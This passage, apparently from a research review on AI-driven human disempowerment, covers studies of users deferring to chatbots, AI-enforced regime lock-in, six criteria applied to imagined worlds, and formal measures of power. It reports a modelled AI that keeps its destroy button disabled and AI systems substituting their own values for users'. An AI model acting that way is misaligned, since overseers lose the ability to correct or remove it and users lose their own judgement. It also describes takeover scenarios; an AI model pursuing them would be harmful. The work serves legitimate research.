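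Signs of actual reality distortion appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote and came back to say "it wasn't me". No signs of actual value judgement distortion appeared, but this is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because the main sign would be regret, and someone who has adopted the AI's standard would have no reason to feel it.

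Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. They also became more common in this sample during 2025, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's words, or adopted its value judgements, and regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Training models on user approval could therefore reward disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with 360 invented prompts and a preference model, which scores answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such answers.

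The study covers one week of one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't follow a user over months. Anthropic has since analysed about 250,000 conversations each for Stanford and Oxford, but these analyses also cover only Claude. The severe rates are less certain than they look, because agreement within one level is a lenient standard when severe cases are so rare. Moderate action distortion potential appeared in about 0.9% of conversations. If Opus had wrongly graded 2% of those as severe, the resulting severe rate would be 0.018%, about the same as the rate in the table.

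The definition is also narrow. A prisoner who understands her situation and acts on her values counts as situationally empowered, and so would a resident who knew she couldn't move the road. Lost skills count as disempowerment only if people need them to see the world accurately or act on their values, so Sharma and colleagues don't think that losing the ability to navigate by the stars disempowers anyone. Their study is therefore much more about deferring to AI than about depending on it.

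### When the AI is wrong, or gone

Unlike observers of conversations, experimenters can deliberately make the AI wrong, and they can take it away.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and distinguish it from using AI for a discrete task, as one uses a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on puzzles designed to tempt them into a wrong answer, and some could consult a chatbot whose accuracy the experimenters secretly varied. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Financial incentives and feedback raised the share of faulty advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to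 cognitive surrender*.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure visual details in films. Some could consult an AI model that nearly always got the answers wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less and did somewhat better, but still rarely said they didn't know. Pension decisions are very different from film trivia, and people might be more careful with their savings, but a saver who consults AI could still end up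 both worse informed and more confident.

People seem to follow AI advice on serious matters. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, 75% reported following its advice, but the advice did not improve their well-being. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* puts the figure at about 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. Following the advice does not necessarily mean giving up one's own judgement, since some of these people may have thought it over and agreed.

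Repeated chatbot use may change whom people ask for advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They became slightly more willing to take its advice over that time. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. This did not happen in the third group, whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. Personalisation did not make people accept more impossible suggestions or change their confidence in their own abilities. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much would have changed without one.

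One way to test dependence on AI is to take it away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 for twelve fraction problems, then removed it without warning for three more. These people solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for people who had worked alone from the start. But the experimenters had excluded anyone who solved too few of the first twelve, and AI help let some weak solvers avoid exclusion. In a second experiment that fixed this, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in how often people gave up was no longer statistically significant. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to do fractions, so these results are better evidence of missed practice and reduced motivation than of lost skill.

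There is less evidence over longer periods, and lasting loss of skill remains plausible but unproven. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. GPT-4 improved their performance in maths practice by 48%, but they did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies at several centres. Doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop.

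How people use AI seems to matter as much as whether they use it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. In the disc game, the only group that clearly beat the unassisted players was the one that often explained its reasoning to the AI. These people chose their own methods, so they may have been more motivated to begin with. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), puzzle-solvers who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for the rest, but here too the groups may have differed from the start, since weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The school trial provides stronger evidence, as a version of the tutor designed to support learning largely avoided the harm. An AI adviser could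 likewise ask the saver to state her own goals before ranking any plans.

### Culture without human hosts

Much of what people want comes from culture, which Kulveit and colleagues understand broadly as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They compare cultural change to evolution, with recipes, songs and ideologies competing to spread. Until now, these could spread only through people. Many spread by helping the people who adopted them. Others exploited human weaknesses, but the damage was limited because a practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it.

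AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss songs, and could eventually do so mostly with one another. A cultural practice might then spread because AI systems transmit it easily, even if it was useless or harmful to people. Human culture might still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which produce more elaborate work than ever but have little influence on the states around them. In the worst case, an ideology that was ruinous for people could keep spreading because its spread no longer depended on them. This part of their argument is more speculative than the economic part, since people still choose most of what they read and watch, and cultures have learned to resist harmful media before.

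### From individuals to humanity

Even if many people defer to AI, humanity may not lose anything as a group. Suppose ten million savers have 20,000 each, or 200 billion in total, and keep 10% of it in young companies. If different AI advisers persuade half of them to raise that share to 15% and the other half to lower it to 5%, every saver has changed her plans, but young companies still have 20 billion. If one adviser persuades all of them to lower it to 5%, young companies lose half their funding, although each saver has moved only 1,000. Individual changes add up when they are in the same direction, which might happen if most people used a few similar models.

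Even then, people could notice the result and reverse it, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer. They would lose that ability only if they also lost the means of finding out that something was wrong or that others objected. This could happen if the few people whose job is to check, such as auditors and regulators, came to rely on the same models. It could also happen if savers talked about money only with their advisers, because a saver who never hears that her neighbours also gave up their plans can't organise with them.

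Competition could spread the effects further. Sharma and colleagues expect people working with AI to compete with people working without it before AI systems compete on their own. If the assisted workers win because they are faster, but their output reflects their values less, more of the economy and culture will drift from what people care about, even if many people never defer to AI.

Voluntary use of AI could also change what a later population wants by changing who is in it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a population of selfish people and people who cooperate if they expect others to. An AI that restricts its user to moral actions makes cooperation credible, so it helps at first. But selfish people gain more from this than cooperators do, so the cooperators' share of the population shrinks, and eventually nobody wants the AI. If people can refuse to deal with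 one another, the decline need not happen. This is a theoretical result with no data behind it.

Humanity could also lose its influence while everyone's judgement stayed intact, if nobody needed people's work and governments could ignore their votes.

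## Criteria combined and tested on imagined worlds

A loss of influence may not last. Suppose the town council votes in March to move the road and nothing happens. By September it has found engineers who can work without the AI systems, and they move it. The residents have had a bad six months, but they still run their town. They would be much worse off if no such engineers were left.

Sienicki and Sienicki therefore call disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Temporarily relying on AI or losing control is not enough. A long wait doesn't prove permanence either. If the residents still can't move the road in 2080, an observer can report that they haven't recovered by then. To say that they never will, she has to explain why they would continue to have no realistic means of recovery.

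People's present influence can also differ greatly from their prospects, so Sienicki and Sienicki use one quantity for how much agency people have now and another for the probability that they will not permanently lose it. A town with almost no influence may soon recover it, while a country whose citizens still decide most things may be training its last generation of human judges. An investigator could find out how much influence people have today, but any claim that a loss is permanent is partly a forecast.

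### Legal, practical and cognitive reversibility

A handover of power is legally reversible if the rules allow people to end it. It is practically reversible if they could end it without unbearable losses, and cognitively reversible if they could recognize that something was wrong and imagine running things differently.

Suppose the council can cancel its contract with the AI supplier at ninety days' notice, but the depot holds only three weeks' food and training people to run it would take two years. The council then has the legal right to take back control but no practical way to do it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn of this situation, in which formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. Sahoo adds that once an institution's ability to challenge AI falls below some threshold, it is hard to rebuild, because restoring it takes money that could go to AI systems already doing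 the work well. In this example, a mayor would have to ask taxpayers to fund fifty trainee planners for several years while they produced worse plans than the AI.

Now suppose the town has trained staff and a year's food, but nobody under forty has seen the council overrule a machine, and most people find the idea absurd. The townspeople could take back the depot in an afternoon, but they probably never will.

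The law matters least of the three, since people have often overthrown governments illegally. A legal right still helps, because it gives people something definite to demand together.

### How an arrangement could last

Lock-in occurs when some feature of the world becomes close to permanent. *What is lock-in* collects several definitions. Stafforini and Vandermerwe count a property as locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a single AGI decision-maker with unchanging values at the top of the world order. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman also proposed a definition based on uncertainty, in which a feature becomes locked in when a wide range of plausible long-run outcomes shrinks to a much smaller one.

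In the essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill prefers this last definition. People tend to imagine lock-in as a state that nobody could leave, which excludes regimes whose rulers could change course but never do. Carlsmith notices a similar problem with defining existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential. A totalitarian regime could still choose an excellent future, so that future remains "open" to it in the same sense that jumping out of a window is open to Carlsmith, although he won't do it. For disempowerment, the solution is to ask who could reverse the arrangement, because if only the ruler can, the people being ruled cannot regain power themselves.

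Regimes have ended because rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and new technology or foreign enemies upset their plans. MacAskill thinks AGI could remove most of these causes. A dominant power could write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it, then put the police and army under systems that obey it. It could store copies of the AGI in several places, and reload the original from time to time to check that its successors had not drifted. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that no regime can be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but that it would be much easier to make AI supporters permanently loyal.

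A regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to become secure for another 20, and uses those to become secure for another 40. Suppose it has a 95% chance of surviving each stage. After ten stages it has ruled for

10 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10,230 years,

and the chance of getting that far is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each stage had lasted only 10 years, the same run of luck would have taken it through a single century. The result depends on each success making the next period of security twice as long, and no government has ever managed that for long. As evidence that rulers will try, Forethought lists purges from the Albigensian Crusade to the Khmer Rouge. The Khmer Rouge lost power within four years, so the list is better evidence of ambition than of success.

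Lock-in and disempowerment are also different. An AI-enforced constitution that guaranteed free elections forever would lock in human influence. And people could stay powerless for thousands of years in a world with no single decision-maker, where everything else kept changing.

### Six criteria

No single theory of power covers every case, so this section combines criteria from several. The following set is a proposal, and others could reasonably choose differently.

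1. **Scope:** which decisions are at stake? Pettit singles out basic liberties, while Bales also considers the course of civilisation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* adds that losing control at a less important level need not mean losing it at a more important one.
2. **Influence:** would outcomes differ if people wanted something else? This extends Dahl's comparison of probabilities to groups, with Ingham and Lovett's condition that enough people want the change strongly enough.
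3. **Control:** can people check whoever carries the decisions out? This is Pettit's later test of arbitrary power.
4. **Inclusion:** how many people share the influence and control? Pettit requires equal shares among citizens.
5. **Independence of judgement:** are people's wishes their own? This comes from Lukes and from Sharma and colleagues.
6. **Reversibility:** could people restore what they have lost by their own efforts? This comes from Sienicki and Sienicki and the work on lock-in.

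A complete claim of disempowerment specifies who has lost power (inclusion) and over what (scope). To have power, a group needs influence, control and independence of judgement. It is disempowered in some area if it has lost any of these three and can't restore it by its own efforts within a reasonable time. The disempowerment is permanent if this condition will never end.

Meeting only one or two of the three criteria would not be enough. Citizens who could dismiss any official, but whose officials could change nothing, would have control but no influence. If a ruler happened to grant people's wishes, they would have influence without control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as setting attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and reliably achieving them. The condition about foregone conclusions excludes a council that only ever votes for what the AI systems were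 about to do anyway, since it makes no difference even though it achieves all its goals.

Independence of judgement is necessary because a person can influence a decision with views that are not her own. Suppose a woman who loves a forest is short of time and asks an AI model to write her comment for a planning inquiry. The model puts in its own view of what matters, and the planners act on that view. Sharma and colleagues hold that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if the intention is good.

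All six criteria are matters of degree, and no theory sets a natural threshold. One town might need a month to replace its AI systems, while another might need twenty years. The proposal gives clear answers only where a loss is very large or very small.

Theorists would disagree with several parts of the proposal. Anyone who agrees with Paley that freedom is secure non-interference would drop control as a separate requirement, since a ruler who reliably does what people want gives them all the influence they need. Lovett would say that people can lose influence without being dominated, which the proposal allows. Bales would count humanity as still enfranchised if one human steered civilisation, so for him avoiding a loss to the species requires almost no inclusion. Critics of Lukes would worry that the criterion of independence of judgement lets observers overrule what people say they want.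 That risk is serious, and observers should probably use the criterion only when they have specific evidence, such as that a population has a single source of advice.

### Six worlds

This section tests the criteria on six imagined worlds. In each, the scope is how shared institutions are run and the long-term course of civilisation.

| World | Influence | Control | Who shares power | Own judgement | Way back | Verdict |
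|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind superintelligence | Yes, while it agrees | No | Nobody | Unclear | Only if it agrees | Disempowered |
| Dividend society | Yes | Yes | All adults | Mostly | Not needed yet | Not disempowered |
| Dictator with an AI army | The dictator's only | The dictator's only | One person | Unclear | Only if the dictator agrees | All but one disempowered |
| Tested delegation | Yes | Yes | All adults | Mostly | Shown in part | Not disempowered |
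| Competing AI firms | Very little | Over single firms at most | Nobody | Perhaps intact | Only by joint action worldwide | Disempowered |
| Poor, masterless world | Local only | Little to check | Widely spread | Intact | Open if people can rebuild | Disempowered, perhaps not for good |

**The kind superintelligence** grants nearly every request, such as moving a road, but nobody can overrule it. The residents therefore have influence only by its permission. Sparrow and Luck both accept this but disagree about whether it matters. The residents' independence of judgement is hard to assess because the superintelligence is also their best adviser, and no rival is clever enough to check its advice. A promise to return power on request would not restore their power, since they would depend on the superintelligence to keep the promise. If it did hand over the power grid, and people then ran the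 grid for ten years with the means to keep it, they would have regained power over the grid.

In **the dividend society**, AI does all the work and no one has a job. Everyone owns shares that the courts protect, and governments that lose elections leave office. By these criteria its people have not lost power, but they may be likely to lose it later. If there were a 2% chance each year that a defeated government would stay in office for good, the chance of this happening within fifty years would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

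In **the dictator** case, the species keeps its influence but nearly every person loses theirs. Forethought considers it much more likely that the regime's subjects would support it than secretly hate it, as most people imagine, because the regime could design the preferences of new AI beings and probably of human children. It would then not need to watch or threaten anyone, and a survey might find 99% approval.

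This case counts as disempowerment under the criterion of independent judgement. However, people whose designers made them loyal from birth have never held other wishes, so none of them has personally lost anything. Calling this a loss requires comparing them with earlier generations, or with how they would have turned out if nobody had chosen their loyalties for them.

In **tested delegation**, AI does 98% of a country's public work. Every year, each of the country's ten regions runs its hospitals, courts and power stations without AI for two weeks. Voters once stopped a dam that both the government and its AI systems supported, and the systems complied. This record is much better evidence that people could take back control than a contract clause saying they can.

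Even so, passing these regional tests may not show that the whole country could manage without AI. Suppose each region needs 5,000 engineers during its two weeks, and the country has 12,000. That is enough for any two regions at the same time, so every yearly test succeeds, but all ten together would need 50,000. The country has shown only that it can replace a faulty system in one region. That may be enough if it can always switch to AI systems from an independent supplier.

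**The competing AI firms** have no ruler. A regulator can close any one of them, but its rivals take over its orders the next day. People may fully understand their situation and hate it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and this world is an extreme example. The influence criterion is enough to identify the disempowerment here because it doesn't require a ruler.

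**The poor, masterless world** follows a collapse that AI helped to cause. Scattered towns have no power grid, no AI and no national government. Nobody gives the survivors orders, and they can think what they like, but they have very little power because they have little to eat and can't affect anything more than a day's walk away. Sienicki and Sienicki would class this as a collapse, and they note that even a collapse lasting centuries could be recoverable. If the survivors keep enough knowledge to rebuild, their loss is severe but possibly temporary.

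AI might do almost the same work and produce the same hospitals in the kind superintelligence's world as in the country that tests its delegation. The two worlds get opposite verdicts because people could stop the AI only in the country.

### Whether a good life makes up for lost control

Many people would rather live under the kind superintelligence than in the poor world with no master. They can still agree that the superintelligence's subjects have lost power. Whether that loss is bad, and how bad, is a separate question.

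In a 2024 online discussion of Dung's argument, Matthew Barnett objected that "disempowerment" covers both a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live very well and one in which AI systems keep them poor and oppressed. Barnett thinks the first future is acceptable and more or less what will happen by default. Even a 1% share could be a large income, because if the world economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times what the world produces today. Dung replied that he mainly had oppression or extinction in mind, and that both conclusions would be significant but differ ethically.

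A comfortable life is worth less if it could end at any moment. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* says humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long. Barnett expects the law to protect them. He points out that any individual is already far weaker than everyone else combined, yet most people don't live in fear, because society upholds laws against murder and theft. But the people who could rob an individual also rely on those laws. AI systems might need property law among themselves and still leave humans out of it, as slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free men.

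Control may be part of a good life as well as a way to protect one. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, from one's own motives and without external control. Losing it would mean giving up decisions about everything from one's values to whom one loves. This is a strong objection to a world in which AI runs people's private lives. It is a weaker objection to the world run by the kind superintelligence, where people might choose their own faith, friends and work, and lack only a say in how the world is run, which most people have very little of now.

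Contented people may also be living by mistaken values. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people now abhor some moral views that were once common, and that future generations may want to move past some of ours. If today's treatment of farm animals is a terrible wrong, a well-fed civilisation whose AI systems kept applying the values of 2026 might continue it for a thousand years without complaint. This is a good reason to keep institutions open to correction, but not quite a reason to keep humans in charge of them, because human rulers can also stop revising their values, and an AI ruler might be open to argument.

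Carlsmith put a 95% probability on the claim that permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, though he said he hadn't thought about this premise very much. In his 2021 figures, the probabilities of his other premises multiply to give about a 5.4% chance of such disempowerment by 2070. Multiplying by 95% gives his total of roughly 5%. A reader who accepted all his forecasts but gave this value judgment a probability of only 50% would get 2.7%, about half his estimate of existential risk.

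Some arguments that there would be no catastrophe apply poorly to disempowerment without extinction. Thorstad lists the views that creating people with good lives doesn't make the world better and that our descendants might suffer. Both are replies to the concern that a future without humans would be a loss, and they do little to lessen concern for people who are already alive when they lose their influence.

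### Whether the line between humans and AI is arbitrary

Barnett raised another objection in January 2025, in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that few people regret the aristocracy's decline during the industrial revolution, since individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse and most other people gained. AI systems might also be moral patients (beings whose interests matter morally). Barnett thinks it could then be good for them to grow more powerful and pursue their own goals peacefully, as we let children do. He finds it arbitrary to divide minds into biological and silicon. Dividing them into sentient and non-sentient seems more plausible to him, but that may not separate humans from AI.

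Some definitions have the problem of counting a loss of power over others as disempowerment. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024), for example, counts people as disempowered if they lose their current independence and their dominance over nature and other beings. By that standard, having to stop mistreating conscious machines would disempower people. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work *Reframing AI Loss of Control* discusses, notes that self-control is usually good while control over others, as in slavery, is not. The six criteria partly avoid this problem because they concern people's say over their own lives and institutions, a say that can be shared with others.

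Sharing political power with AI systems could still be hard to do fairly. Suppose 8 billion humans live with 8 billion AI citizens and everyone has one vote, so humans cast half the votes. If each AI citizen then makes seven copies of itself, there are 64 billion of them, and the human share falls to one-ninth. Each human still has the same vote as each AI, so nobody has obviously broken the rule of equality, but only the AIs can multiply at will, a problem that theorists of equal citizenship have never had to deal with.

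The objection also doesn't show that an AI civilisation would be good. MacAskill points out that AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who calls this bad in the long run must judge that civilisation to be worse than a human-controlled one. The view that it would be fine also depends on a comparison, because it assumes the AI civilisation would be about as good. Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems will come to share good values just because those values are right. Someone can count everyone's interests equally and still think that a particular set of AI systems would use the future badly.

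People may also have reasons to care about human influence that don't depend on humans mattering more. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons for prolonging our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He is writing about extinction, but something similar seems true of influence. A woman who has spent thirty years restoring a wetland has good reason to want a say in what happens to it, even if she doesn't believe she is worth more than anyone else. Such reasons have limits. They allow parents to feed their own children first, but not to enslave other people's children for their benefit.

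That limit may restrict how people can keep control. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AI systems with moral status to serve us willingly would violate their autonomy. If he is right, the dividend society and the country that tests its delegation could both be seriously wronging their AI systems, even though their human citizens have kept power. The yearly two-week shutdowns might be harmless to those systems, like sleep, or terrible, like death.

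Carlsmith wants people to avoid losing control to AI before they understand what is at stake, including which artificial systems deserve moral concern. He thinks we have very little idea how to identify those systems. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to power over AI. People can share control later if they keep it now, but they may be unable to regain it once they lose it. If some AI systems already deserve moral concern, though, the delay would harm them, so the case for keeping control in the meantime is stronger if people make a serious effort to find out which ones do.

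## Formal measures of power and what they miss

The six criteria have no numerical scale. Voting theorists, information theorists and political scientists have each developed ways to quantify influence, all based on what would change if someone acted differently or had different wishes. These measures hold different things fixed, so they can give different answers about who has power and whether anyone has lost it.

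### Votes that never count

The oldest of these measures are for committees and shareholders. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed an index of voting power in 1954, and John Banzhaf proposed another in 1965. Both depend on how often a voter is decisive, meaning that her vote settles the result given how everyone else votes. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, define the Banzhaf index of one voter among n as

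(number of ways the others can vote that make her decisive) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The denominator is the number of ways the others could vote yes or no. The Shapley–Shubik index uses the same decisive cases but weights each by s!(n − 1 − s)!/n!, where n is the number of voters and s is the number of others who vote yes.

Suppose a motion at a company needs 51 of 100 votes to pass. A fund run by AI holds 60, and two pension funds run by people hold 20 each. The AI-run fund can pass or block the motion alone, so the people have no power over the result even though they hold 40% of the votes.

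| Votes (AI-run fund, two human funds) | Banzhaf: AI-run fund | Banzhaf: each human fund | Shapley–Shubik: AI-run fund | Shapley–Shubik: each human fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 51, 25, 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50, 25, 25 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 45, 35, 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the AI-run fund goes from 50 votes to 51, people's share of the votes drops by one percentage point and they lose all their power. Anyone tracking only vote share would probably dismiss the change as minor.

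The two indices are based on different assumptions about the other voters. A voter's Banzhaf index is her chance of being decisive if each of the others votes by tossing a fair coin. Her Shapley–Shubik index is her chance if the others all vote yes with the same unknown probability. Both assumptions can be badly wrong for AI. For example, a company might have 101 shareholders with one vote each, 50 of them human and 51 run by AI. If they all toss coins, each human is decisive about 8% of the time. If the 51 are copies of one model and always vote alike, no human is ever decisive, even though the list of shareholders is the same.

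Some theorists therefore want to measure actual power, using what the other voters really prefer. The objection is that this turns a question about who can get what into one about who does get what. Basteck and Lojkine answer it by holding everyone else's preferences fixed and varying only one person's. The outcomes she can bring about this way are her menu. A disenfranchised citizen who happens to agree with the majority gets what she wants, but her menu has only one item. Basteck and Lojkine also prove that such luck can't be systematic under rules where nobody gains by misstating her preferences, given a mild assumption about which preferences are possible. Under these conditions, one rule serves a person at least as well as another in every case only if it always gives her at least as large a menu.

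The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote decides the result, but not whether the result has any effect. On a council of seven members with equal votes who decide by simple majority, each member is decisive in 20 of the 64 ways the others can vote, so each has an index of about 0.31. They would have the same index even if the council could not carry out its decisions, such as a decision to move a road. The index also leaves out who decides what the council votes on.

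### Influence in bits

People mostly influence the world by doing things other than voting. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a more general measure in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the maximum amount of information that someone's actions can carry about what happens later:

E = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [p(s′|a) / p(s′)]

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state of the world, and the sum runs over all actions and states. I(A; S′) is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over every way of mixing the available actions, including mixtures the person would never use. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani stress in *Empowerment* (2013) that the measure covers only potential influence.

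Suppose a woman can set her heating to 16, 18, 20 or 22 degrees, and the flat reliably reaches whatever she chooses. Her four actions lead to four different outcomes, so her empowerment over the temperature is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the boiler can no longer get above 20, the top two settings give the same result, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every setting gives 18 degrees, her empowerment is zero. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains that an agent has no control when all its actions lead to the same state.

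Influence measured in bits may be worthless to the person who has it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an assistant that can give a person one of two control panels for three turns. One has seven switches that affect nothing she wants. She can flip one switch or none each turn, which makes eight options, so her empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. The other lets her reach any of four goals but scores only about 3.7 bits. An assistant trained to maximise her empowerment would give her the useless switches. Similarly, a comfortable society whose members had endless games but no say over its laws could score very well.

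One remedy is to count only the parts of the world that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that picks out the features an agent wants to control. But someone has to choose the sensor, and one that covered only private life would miss disenfranchisement.

### A master who complies

Now suppose an AI system runs the heating and the woman can only make requests, all of which it has granted so far. The formula treats the system's behaviour as a fixed part of her surroundings, like the boiler. Her four requests still lead to four certain outcomes, so her empowerment is still 2 bits.

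But the system could ignore her and keep the flat at 18 degrees whatever she asked. To take account of this, we can calculate her empowerment for each thing the system is able to do, and keep the lowest result:

E(worst) = min over the system's possible policies of max I(A; S′)

For her, this is 0 bits. Other arrangements would give her the same 2 bits in practice but a different worst case:

| Who controls the heating | While she gets what she asks for | Worst case |
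|---|---|---|
| A system that can do as it likes | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| A system that can only impose a limit of 20 degrees | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
| The woman herself, by hand | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Only the worst case captures domination, because domination depends on what a master could do. A master's kindness and a law restraining him give the same result in the middle column, but only the law changes the last column.

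The main difficulty is deciding what the system "could" do. If that includes anything physically possible, everyone scores zero on everything, since a neighbour could always cut the pipes. The minimum should cover only what some agent could do without anyone being able to stop or punish it. Deciding which actions meet that condition requires a judgement about courts, police and public opinion that no formula can supply.

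### Measures built for AI systems

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, base their measure on goals. Let C(g) be the probability that a person would attain goal g if she pursued it, reduced somewhat for delay. Her individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have and ζ, which is greater than 1, rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can be certain of any one of four goals has 2 bits, as before. Someone with an even chance at each of the four has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

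This catches a failure that empowerment misses. Suppose the system swaps the heating settings, so that a request for 16 degrees gives 22 and so on. Her actions still carry 2 bits of information, but she never gets the temperature she asked for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that no measure with this indifference to labels can guarantee that people attain anything. (A person who worked out the swap could of course get round it, which may be harder with a tax system than with a radiator.)

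Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to raise human power over the long term. They first combine everyone's individual power at one time into P, then combine P over time into L:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ], summed over times t

E is the average over uncertain futures, and γ, a number below 1, gives later times less weight. The other parameters, ξ, η and ρ, are positive, and increasing them gives more weight to the people, times and futures with the least power.

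The tests so far are small. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes one in which a simulated robot shared a small grid with one human behind a locked door. The robot's only reward was an earlier version of the measure, and it didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way.

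The 2026 paper derives mathematically what such a system would do in simple situations. The system would limit a menu to about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β is how reliably the person chooses well. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options. If people gave the wrong order 10% of the time, the system would ask them to confirm once before acting. With most settings of the model, it would leave its pause button working but disable the button that destroys it, because people would have less power without its help.

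That last result is awkward for a measure of human power. A system that nobody can get rid of has taken away much of people's control, yet this measure counts that as a benefit to them. The score depends on how the AI system actually behaves, so people living under the kind superintelligence could have a great deal of measured power. In the 2025 version, people plan for the worst that the system has not ruled out, which gives it a reason to make binding promises, but the score is still based on its actual behaviour. Heitzig and Potham mention that the system could be made to assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even trying to minimise human power. This would reduce people's dependence on the system and bring the measure closer to the worst case.

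Scale is becoming less of an obstacle to measuring empowerment. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats empowerment as the number of skills an agent can carry out from where it is, and an agent that maximised this number built a house in the game Crafter. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimated the empowerment of AI agents with errors of 0.7% to 28%. Both papers are about artificial agents, and measuring people's power also requires a model of how people behave and a list of what they might want.

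Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer something that an auditor could calculate from the records of a system in use. Let P̄ be how often people get what they were trying to get, and q how often an outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random. Then

P̄ log₂(P̄/q) + (1 − P̄) log₂((1 − P̄)/(1 − q))

is a minimum for how much the outcomes reveal about people's goals. If each outcome satisfies exactly one of four possible goals, q is 25%. A success rate of 90% gives 1.37 bits, and a rate of 50% gives 0.21. But a rate of 0% gives 0.42, because a system that always avoids what people want also reveals something about what they want. An auditor would therefore have to report the success rate as well. She would also need to know what people were trying to do, which records often don't show. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on this number, since that would corrupt the measurement.

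### Whether policy follows opinion

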